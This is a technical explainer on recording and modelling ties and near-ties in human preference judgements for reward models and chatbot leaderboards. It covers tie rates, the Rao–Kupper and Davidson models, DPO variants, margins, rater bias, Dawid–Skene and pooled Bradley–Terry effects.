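Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and a small difference between neighbouring sculptors shouldn't make comparison impossible, so Mozart should also be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics dispute this argument, but the example illustrates how a reply that can't be ranked against one alternative may still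 be clearly better than another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. If two replies are on a par, a forced choice could split raters evenly without any of them making a mistake.

A developer can check whether raters are undecided because they lack knowledge by giving them more time or information. If they still can't choose, giving both replies the same score is risky, because any small improvement to the practical reply would raise its score above the kind one's. A language model trained on those scores could learn to give practical replies every time.

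### Ways of recording a near-tie

A forced choice suits most perceptual questions, because raters' answers lean towards the physically correct one even when the difference is below the threshold. In an evaluative task, raters with no preference may instead pick a reply because of its length or position.

Raters differ widely in how often they use a tie option to report no preference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which covers aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Raters who reported more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. These raters may also agree less because many ties produce a coarser ranking, which is less likely to match a detailed consensus closely.

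Some interfaces also let people reject both options. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose either reply, a tie or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote means the voter found neither reply good enough, but they may still think one was better.

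Developers should record "tie" and "both are bad" votes separately. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. The same voters also became harsher over time, which suggests that their standards rose. A developer who counted both kinds of vote as ties would have wrongly concluded that the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

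Strength labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" let raters mark a near-tie and still name a winner. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the labels in HelpSteer3, the collection of chatbot comparisons by Wang and colleagues, by withholding one rater's answer and checking whether stronger preferences from the other raters predicted which reply that person preferred. The paper concludes that strength labels carry relevant information, but it does not conclude that the steps between them are equal. Scoring the labels 1, 2 and 3 therefore assumes equal steps, which the data don't support.

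*ResponseRank* (2025) uses three other clues to how strong a preference is: whether the rater calls it slight or clear, how quickly they finish, and how much raters agree. Speed is hard to interpret because some people read faster than others, some replies are longer, and the recorded time includes writing justifications. The paper therefore compares times only between the same rater's answers on texts of similar length. It also compares stated strengths only within each rater's answers, because raters may use "slight" and "clear" differently.

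Sliders record the most detail, but raters use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. A 20-point gap on a slider may likewise be large for a cautious rater but small for one who uses the whole scale.

For evaluative questions, a tie option is worth offering, with one more click to give the reason. The reasons could be the four in the table above, with "both are bad" as a separate question. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, also distinguishes cases in which the criterion doesn't apply at all. A rater asked which of two poems is more factually accurate needs a way to report that the question doesn't apply. People may misreport their reasons, so the developer should check a sample of ties by repeating the comparisons and by slightly improving one of the options.

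### How often people report ties

Published tie rates vary widely, even for the same website. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports rates for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers three datasets from the same site. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 13,952 comparisons of written arguments. The table also includes *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared replies written with and without access to their personal information.

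| Judgements | Ties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023–24 | 19%, plus 17% "both are bad" | Chen and colleagues |
| Median pair of models on Chatbot Arena | 11% | *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* |
| Closely matched models on Chatbot Arena | 21% (median) | *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* |
| Three Chatbot Arena datasets | 30–40% | Tang and colleagues |
| Quality of written arguments | 14–18% | *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* |
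| Replies with and without personal information | 18% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

Tang and colleagues probably report a higher rate because they count "both are bad" as a draw. Adding the two shares from Chen and colleagues gives 36%, which is within Tang and colleagues' range. All these questions are evaluative, so the figures don't show whether ties are more common in evaluative judgements than in perceptual ones.

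In the personal-information study, people called 148 of 821 comparisons "about the same", even though a language model had picked out pairs with substantial differences. So few of those ties are likely to mean that the person couldn't see a difference. The tie rate also depends on what people are comparing. When both replies came from the same model under ordinary instructions, it ranged from 9.8% to 21.1% depending on the model.

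Two of the papers report conflicting evidence on whether ties mean the models are close in quality. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, pairs of models with more evenly divided votes had more ties, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and how close two models' ratings were. If they counted "both are bad" as a draw, that could explain part of the conflict, because two models can both fail on a hard question whether or not they are equally good.

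Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model, rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 users' questions. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. They also found that rating systems usually predicted votes slightly better when they ignored draws while updating the models' ratings, even though the votes being predicted included draws.

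A tie on an easy question can be good evidence that two replies are equal, but it doesn't show that the models are equal. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both say Paris. This distinction matters more for a leaderboard, which scores models, than for a reward model, which scores replies. The next step, fitting a probability model that includes ties, has to account for the difference between equal replies and equal models.

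An AI judge may report ties at a different rate than people do. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the language models labelled up to 74% of comparisons as ties for some prompts and aspects of argument quality.

### Repeating slight and strong preferences

If "slightly better" marks a near-tie, raters should reverse those answers more often than "much better" ones. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, gives a separate rate for each label:

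| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The researchers decided that the slight preferences were too inconsistent and used only "much better" labels to train and test their reward model. This left 291 of the 821 judgements.

The test is too small to justify a general rule. The difference between the two rates is about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points even if every answer is independent. The true margin is probably wider, because all the answers came from only ten people.

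Even an inconsistent preference can contain useful information. If raters report no ties and are all equally inconsistent, a match rate of 58.6% means that they pick their usual choice about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many such answers could help a model learn small differences, if training doesn't treat each one as certain.

Dropping slight preferences also changes what a test score means. The reward model in this study predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, but as with DreamSim's unanimous triplets, the score doesn't show how well the model handles close comparisons. It is safer to collect and keep slight preferences and ties, then decide how to use them in training.

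### Rating gaps and the threshold

Sliders seem to offer a direct way to measure the indifference threshold. In the text and audio study by Broukhim and colleagues, when raters chose a winner, they scored the two replies a median of 34 points apart for text and 20 for audio. When they called a tie, the average gap was 3.3 points for text and 3.9 for audio.

Neither 34 nor 20 is a threshold. They are typical gaps among comparisons that already had a winner, so they depend on how different the replies were as well as on when people stopped reporting ties. An invented example with 1,000 comparisons shows the problem:

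| Gap in ratings | Comparisons | Ties | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 5–9 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10–14 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 15 or more | 400 | 20 | 5% |

If we define the threshold as the gap at which half the answers are ties, it is about 7 points here. Of the 680 comparisons with a winner, 380 have a gap of at least 15 points, so their median gap is more than twice the threshold. Adding more pairs with an obvious winner would raise that median without changing the threshold.

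The gaps also changed with how the conversation was presented. On one set of 30 prompts, the average gap when a winner was declared was 41 points for text, 29 for the study's standard voice and 37 for the most expressive voice. On another 30 prompts, it was 17 points when people heard the earlier conversation in a single voice and 29 when each speaker had a different voice. A cut-off chosen for one synthetic voice may therefore not suit another.

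Some of these differences come from how people used the slider. In the single-voice group, 10 of the 22 raters hardly varied their ratings, so their gaps were small whatever they thought of the replies. Broukhim and colleagues found a slightly larger average gap, 19.6 points, after excluding the faster half of the group.

To find the threshold, a developer should plot the share of ties against the size of the difference between the two items. It is better to vary that difference through a series of controlled changes than to rely on the rater's own slider scores, which are convenient but which people may adjust to match the choice they are about to make. For photographs, the developer can increase compression in small steps and note the step where viewers stop reporting ties. For chatbot replies, they can remove one supporting fact at a time.

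The threshold for photographs is then in a physical unit that another laboratory can reproduce. A count of lost facts isn't a comparable unit, because losing one fact may ruin a reply while losing another may improve it. The developer can still estimate how many of these edits raters tolerate before they prefer the original, but shouldn't apply that number to other kinds of reply. Some raters never report a tie and others report one a quarter of the time, so the developer should make a separate estimate for each rater who has judged enough pairs.

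## Fitting a model to data with ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives every comparison a winner, so a developer whose raters reported ties has to extend the model or alter the data. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one standard extension in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges declare a tie when their senses aren't sharp enough to detect a difference. In their model, a rater feels a noisy version of the gap between two items and names a winner only if the felt gap exceeds a threshold $\eta$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the items' strengths, $d = s_A - s_B$ the gap between their scores, and $\nu = e^{\eta}$. Then

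$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \nu p_B} = \sigma(d - \eta) \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_B}{\nu p_A + p_B} = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,p_A p_B}{(p_A + \nu p_B)(\nu p_A + p_B)}$$

With $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. Suppose instead that A is four times as strong as B and $\nu = 2$, which gives a threshold of about 0.69 on the score scale. A wins $4/(4+2) = 66.7\%$ of the time, B wins $1/(1+8) = 11.1\%$, and the other 22.2% are ties. With the same $\nu$, two equally strong items would tie a third of the time.

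Davidson started from a rule of Luce's, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The rule is that the odds of A beating B should equal the ratio of their strengths. The Rao–Kupper model breaks it, since in the example A is four times as strong as B but wins six times as often. Davidson kept the rule and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

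$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + \nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are, but it doesn't represent a minimum difference that a rater can perceive. Setting it to 0 gives Bradley–Terry. Some papers write $2\nu$ where this formula has $\nu$. As the gap in strength between two items grows, ties become rare more slowly than in the Rao–Kupper model. A Davidson model with $\nu = 1$ and a Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 2$ both predict that equally strong items tie a third of the time. If one item is 100 times as strong as the other, the Davidson model predicts a tie 9% of the time and the Rao–Kupper model 1.5%.

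### The training loss

As with Bradley–Terry, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the rater reported. For the Rao–Kupper model, with $d$ as the winner's score minus the loser's, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log \sigma(d - \eta) \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\big[\sigma(d + \eta) - \sigma(d - \eta)\big]$$

For the Davidson model they are

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-d} + \nu e^{-d/2}\big) \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = L_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{d}{2} - \log \nu$$

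A win for the higher-scored item pushes the two scores apart, and a tie pulls them together. In the Rao–Kupper example, at the true gap of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, each win for A widens the gap with a force of 0.33, while each tie narrows it with a force of 0.56 and each win for B with a force of 0.89. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the widening and narrowing forces each total 0.22, so training settles at the true gap.

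Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a reply's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The researchers fixed the threshold so that replies with equal scores would tie half the time.

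For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, made the translations worse. With either tie model, the translations were about as good as after training on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original model. A summarisation task gave similar results. No human reported any of these ties, so the experiments show only that the losses work when the tied versions really are close in quality, which is the easiest case.

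### What happens when raters have to choose

If raters in the example had no tie option and split their ties evenly, A would win $66.7 + 11.1 = 77.8\%$ of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would turn this into a gap of $\ln(0.778/0.222) = 1.25$, about 10% less than the true 1.39. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) made this argument for reward models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They show that if people really follow the Rao–Kupper model, the fitted gap is

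$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. That limit is 0.22 when $\nu = 2$ and 0.96 when $\nu = 5$. With $\nu = 5$, the gap of 1.39 would shrink to 0.84.

The bias shrinks the gaps between scores but never changes which reply scores higher. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, and gaps shrink more on questions where raters would often have reported a tie, so a developer can't undo the bias by multiplying all the scores by a constant. The bias therefore matters most when another model trains on the size of the scores.

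One of the three kinds of experiment Liu, Ge and Zhu ran was a simulation with a known reward function. The tie model recovered reward gaps more accurately than Bradley–Terry did, and its advantage grew with $\nu$.

They then tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, which has no ties. Their algorithm solves the formula for the true gap and subtracts the bias from the network's gap before computing the loss. By the paper's own formula, this subtraction seems to move the network's gap in the wrong direction. In the example, the loss is smallest when the corrected gap is 1.25. The network's own gap is then 1.13, even further from the true gap of 1.39. Fitting Bradley–Terry as usual and solving the formula afterwards would give the right answer if the developer knew $\nu$. Developers can't estimate $\nu$ from forced choices, and the researchers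 tried several values.

The altered loss still improved the results. A very small language model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with $\nu = 5$. In a larger model, replies trained with the altered loss beat those from ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. Removing the bias can't explain the gain in accuracy, because the bias doesn't affect the order of the scores. Either the altered loss helped in some other way, or the small model's gain was due to chance.

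For the third experiment, the researchers had the same two language models mark ties in HH-RLHF. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. Even the higher count is only about 2%, far below the rate at which people choose ties on Chatbot Arena. The tie loss's advantage over ordinary DPO grew as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge that they had no ties from human raters, so the model's mathematics supports it more strongly than these results do.

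### Dropping near-ties

The simplest alternative is to discard ties and train on the remaining pairs with the ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$. Chen, Yang and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs in which one reply was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded closer pairs.

Whether this biases the scores depends on how ties arise. The table uses the earlier example, in which A is four times as strong as B and equally strong items tie a third of the time.

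| | Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 2$ | Davidson, $\nu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Tie | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| B wins | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| True gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gap if ties are split evenly | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Gap if ties are dropped | 1.79 | 1.39 |

Under the Davidson model, dropping ties loses data but doesn't bias the estimated gap between two items. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap, and by more than counting each tie as half a win for each item would shrink it. A developer who has recorded ties can fit both models and check which one predicts new ties better before deciding whether to drop any.

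Dropping ties also leaves a model with no examples of ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues used each trained model's scores to label new translation pairs as clear or tied. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, the labels were correct for 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. After training on both kinds with the Rao–Kupper loss, they were correct for 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. The model trained only on clear pairs usually gave one of two tied translations a far higher score than the other. Another model trained on such scores would learn to prefer one of two equally good translations.

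*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives only weak theoretical support for filtering out close pairs. It bounds the reward lost by acting on imperfect scores. If $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the scores, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ in general, and to $\varepsilon^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ when the best option usually wins clearly, where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as preferences become clearer. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the general bound is 0.1 times a constant, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is about 0.03 times a constant. The support for filtering is weak because $\alpha$ describes how close the options are in the situations the model will face, and deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't make those situations any clearer.

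The most direct evidence on filtering comes from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023). Gooding and Mansoor took comparisons of two summaries that several people had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with the full range of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

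The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. Experts had also rated a separate collection of news summaries for four qualities. The table gives the rank correlations between each model's scores and three of these ratings.

| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
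| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Training on high agreement worked best for factual consistency and less well for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. When the researchers used the reward models to train a summariser, the full-range model again gave the best results, measured by word overlap with human summaries. So close comparisons seem to be useful when mixed with others but nearly useless alone. The study covers only one task, though. The random sample also had much the same spread of agreement as the full-range set, so the differences between their results may be mostly noise.

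Ties may not matter much if the developer only needs to rank a few systems. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) describes a simulation with five text generators in which rankings from pairwise comparisons still had a correlation of 0.8 with rankings by average score when half the comparisons were ties. But the paper also reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly elsewhere when many comparisons were ties.

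### Weighting by strength and adding a margin

When raters say how strongly they prefer a reply, a developer can use the strength in the loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual methods in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. One multiplies the loss by a weight, such as 3 for the strongest preferences and 1 for the weakest:

$$L = -w \log \sigma(d)$$

Another, from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts a margin $m$ that is larger for stronger preferences, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels:

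$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

Weighting judgements by strength of preference gives some raters more votes than others. Suppose 60 people find reply A slightly better and 40 find B much better. With weights of 1 and 3, B gets 120 votes to A's 60, and the fitted gap is 0.69 in B's favour although most people prefer A. The developer may want this result, but choosing the weights means deciding how much a strong preference should count against a larger number of weak ones. It also assumes that different raters mean the same thing by "much better". For image distortion, the same weighting would mostly give extra influence to differences that are easy to see.

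Adding a margin to the loss pushes the chosen reply's score further above the rejected reply's. The formula is identical to the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with $m$ in place of $\eta$, but no tie loss pulls the scores back together. If the developer in the Rao–Kupper example dropped the ties and added a margin of 0.69, the fitted gap would be 2.36, compared with 1.79 without the margin and a true value of 1.39.

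The margin can also come from the split of votes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) set it to

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

where $k$ of $n$ votes go to one reply. An even split gives 0, eight votes out of ten give 0.6 and a unanimous vote gives 1. To avoid paying for more human votes, they sampled ten from a language model for each training pair.

They tested the resulting reward model on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how many out of ten would prefer each reply. The correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several acceptable answers and hardly changed on questions with a single correct answer. It rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on 25 pairs from PRISM, but fell on two of the other five datasets. These samples are small, and the estimates are three people's guesses rather than votes from a population. The method also doesn't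 fully address near-ties. When votes split evenly, the margin is 0 and the loss becomes the ordinary one, which still rewards the model for preferring whichever reply the original rater happened to choose.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that weights and margins don't follow from any account of how people choose a label, so developers have to guess them. They instead use several thresholds to divide the perceived difference between two items into labels, with a difference near zero giving a tie and a slightly larger one giving "slightly better". The network learns the thresholds along with the scores. If the only labels are a tie and a win for either item, this is the Rao–Kupper model. The thresholds need a penalty on their size because, once the model sorts every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores and thresholds together.

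The researchers trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. Averaging their published results over the six combinations gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
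| Strength converted to a probability | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds did best on average, but they came first in only seven of the twelve individual tests. On RM-Bench, their advantage over a margin is one point, which a different language model could reverse.

The method seems more useful for handling raters who use the labels differently. When the researchers shifted between a quarter and all of the strength labels by one level, one model's RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original labels. They also report that the model's mistakes had an average gap of 0.5 in the wrong direction, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Some of that difference may come from the penalty, which keeps all the scores small.

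### Training on the share of votes

If $q$ is the share of raters who chose A, a developer can train on it directly:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1 - q)\log \sigma(-d)$$

A tie counts as half a vote for each side. If $q$ is one item's share of the votes, the loss is smallest when that item's score exceeds the other's by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so an 80–20 split gives a gap of 1.39 and an even split gives 0. Unlike a loss with a margin, this loss stops widening the gap once the scores match the votes, except when the vote is unanimous and the best gap is infinite. With three or five raters per item, unanimous votes are common even when the population is divided, so the developer should limit how close $q$ can get to 0 or 1.

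Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove that labels with more levels reduce the risk of overfitting, assuming the average label equals the true share of people who prefer A. To test this, they generated labels from a strong existing reward model. Training on five levels instead of two raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% and another's from 82.4% to 85.8%.

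They also varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the amount of data the same. With 25%, 50% or 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed within about two points of the result without ties, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. With only ties, both models fell below 50%, because a network can fit such data perfectly by giving every reply the same score. Tied pairs can therefore replace a good part of a dataset with little loss of accuracy, though all these labels were constructed to satisfy the assumption.

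Human labels such as "slightly better" may not correspond to a specific probability. Researchers have suggested telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. This gives the label a number, but raters then report what they believe other people think instead of what they think themselves.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao–Kupper model unnecessary for reward models, because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties and the threshold is one more setting to tune. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds instead, which largely answers the objection about tuning. Whether the objection about predicting ties holds depends on what the scores are for. Counting each tie as half a vote for each reply gives the same gap of 1.25 as forcing raters to choose. That gap is correct if the developer wants scores that reproduce vote shares, but it is too small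 if the scores should measure how far apart the replies seem to raters and the Rao–Kupper model describes those raters.

### One threshold for everyone

The original forms of both tie models use one value of $\nu$ for every rater and question. Individual raters' tie rates in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranged from 0% to 25.7%, which makes a single value doubtful. In the Rao–Kupper model, a rater who reports ties on 25.7% of comparisons must have a threshold of at least 0.53, while a rater who never reports a tie has a threshold near 0.

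On Chatbot Arena, a single threshold for ties doesn't fit all pairs of chatbots either. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that both statistical models' predictions of ties were off by more than 10%. When they gave each pair its own threshold, built from a contribution by each chatbot, the errors in fitting ties fell about a hundredfold. Adding many parameters always improves a model's fit to its own data, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

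The threshold probably varies by question too, since Tang and colleagues found that draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the chatbots' ratings. Among the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely. In the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 2$, increasing the gap from 0 to 1.39 makes ties a third less likely. The comparison isn't exact, because two chatbots with very different ratings can still write equally good replies to a question.

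Ignoring draws improved accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, the rating system used in chess, and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the draws themselves were distorting the ratings.

A wrong threshold distorts the scores as well as the predicted ties. Suppose raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but report ties more readily on factual questions than on creative ones, and the developer uses $\nu = 2$ for both:

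| Question | Win / tie / loss | True gap | Gap fitted with $\nu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 75% / 5% / 20% | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Factual | 50% / 40% / 10% | 1.10 | 0.86 |

The two true gaps are almost the same, but the fitted gap for the creative question is nearly twice the fitted gap for the factual one. Training a language model on these scores would reward improvements in creative writing much more than improvements in factual answers, only because raters use the tie button differently on the two questions.

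A single threshold is more plausible for perceptual judgements than for evaluative ones. If viewers use the same screen at the same distance and compare one kind of distortion, a tie usually means that they couldn't see a difference, and their eyesight limits all of them in a similar way. Weber's law suggests using the logarithm of intensity as the scale. A single threshold is less plausible when people use their own screens, when some need more certainty than others before naming a winner, or when the task mixes blur with changes of colour. In evaluative judgements, a tie can also mean that the rater doesn't care about the difference or can't weigh one merit against another, and there is no reason to expect such ties to begin at the same score gap on every question. The experiments described here all use text or ratings of chatbots, so this contrast is inferred from how ties arise rather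 than measured.

To test the assumption, a developer can let the threshold vary:

$$\log \eta = c + a_{\text{rater}} + b_{\text{question type}}$$

The logarithm keeps the threshold positive, and a penalty on $a$ and $b$ keeps the estimates for raters with few answers close to the average. The developer fits the model with and without the extra terms and checks how well each version predicts ties and winners in held-out comparisons. If $a$ improves the predictions, raters differ in how they use the tie option, and if $b$ does, the kinds of question need separate thresholds. If neither does, one threshold is enough for that dataset.

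## Training when raters hold different views

Raters can differ in which option they prefer and in how readily they report a tie. Researchers who study perception usually treat these differences as measurement error. Their models assume that all raters are judging the same true value, each with a small error.

Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, apply this idea to ratings of video quality. They write the score that viewer $i$ gives video $j$ as

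$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + v_i X$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the video's true quality and $\Delta_i$ is the viewer's bias, a habit of scoring high or low. $X$ is random noise, and $v_i$ is the viewer's inconsistency, which sets the size of the noise. The best estimate of quality is a weighted average of the scores after subtracting each viewer's bias, with weights of $1/v_i^2$.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat score a video 4, 3.2 and 2. Ann usually scores 0.5 too high and Ben 0.5 too low, and each has an inconsistency $v_i$ of 0.5. Cat is unbiased but has an inconsistency of 1. Correcting for bias gives scores of 3.5, 3.7 and 2, which get weights of 4, 4 and 1. The estimate is therefore 3.42, compared with a plain average of 3.07. A rater who clicks at random gets a large $v_i$, so their scores hardly affect the estimate.

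However, $v_i$ measures every departure from the shared value, including a firm difference of opinion. Suppose the other raters score five chatbot replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one rater with opposite values scores them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. This rater's bias is 0 and inconsistency is 2.83, so their scores get 1/32 the weight of Ann's. They might give the same scores a week later, but the model would still weight them much like random clicks.

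### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. It estimates the true answers and the error rates together.

As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, each rater $m$ has a confusion matrix $A_m$. Its entry $A_m(k', k)$ is the chance that the rater answers $k'$ when the correct label is $k$. The method then works as follows:

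1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each rater's confusion matrix and the share $d(k)$ of items with each label.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the chance $q_n(k)$ that item $n$ has label $k$:

$$q_n(k) \propto d(k) \prod_m A_m(y_{nm}, k)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the formula, $y_{nm}$ is rater $m$'s answer to item $n$. Suppose harmful and harmless posts are equally common, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the more accurate rater calls a post harmful and the other two call it harmless, the odds that it is harmful are $\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$ to 1, so the method favours "harmful" even though most of the raters chose "harmless".

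The method assumes that every item has one correct label, that each rater's error rates are the same for all items, and that raters make mistakes independently. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth doesn't always exist, and give artistic evaluation as an example. The method suits rule-based labelling because detailed written guidelines can supply a correct label.

In a survey of values, weighting raters by how often they match the majority can treat people with a minority view as bad raters. Suppose 70 raters share one view of what is harmful and 30 share another. The majority vote follows the 70, who match it 95% of the time, while the 30 match it 60% of the time. Each rater's vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of their odds of matching the majority, which is 2.94 for the larger group and 0.41 for the smaller. A rater in the larger group therefore has about seven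 times the influence of one in the smaller. If the 30 matched the majority less than half the time, their votes for "harmless" would count as evidence that a post was harmful.

### Pooling two groups in one score

A pooled Bradley–Terry model gives every vote the same weight but can still serve one group badly. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The table also gives each group's satisfaction with each answer, out of 10, which raters don't report when they only compare answers.

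| Answer | Satisfaction of the 60% | Satisfaction of the 40% | Average satisfaction | Average vote share | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0.27 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | −0.27 |

A has the highest pooled score, even though the smaller group likes it least. Both groups would have been nearly as happy with B as with their favourite, but the votes don't show this.

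Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count when there is what they call "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but that the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all of them.

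The Borda count does not always follow the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its average vote share is 60%. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average is $(40 + 100)/2 = 70\%$, and B wins overall. If C were removed from the comparison, A would win.

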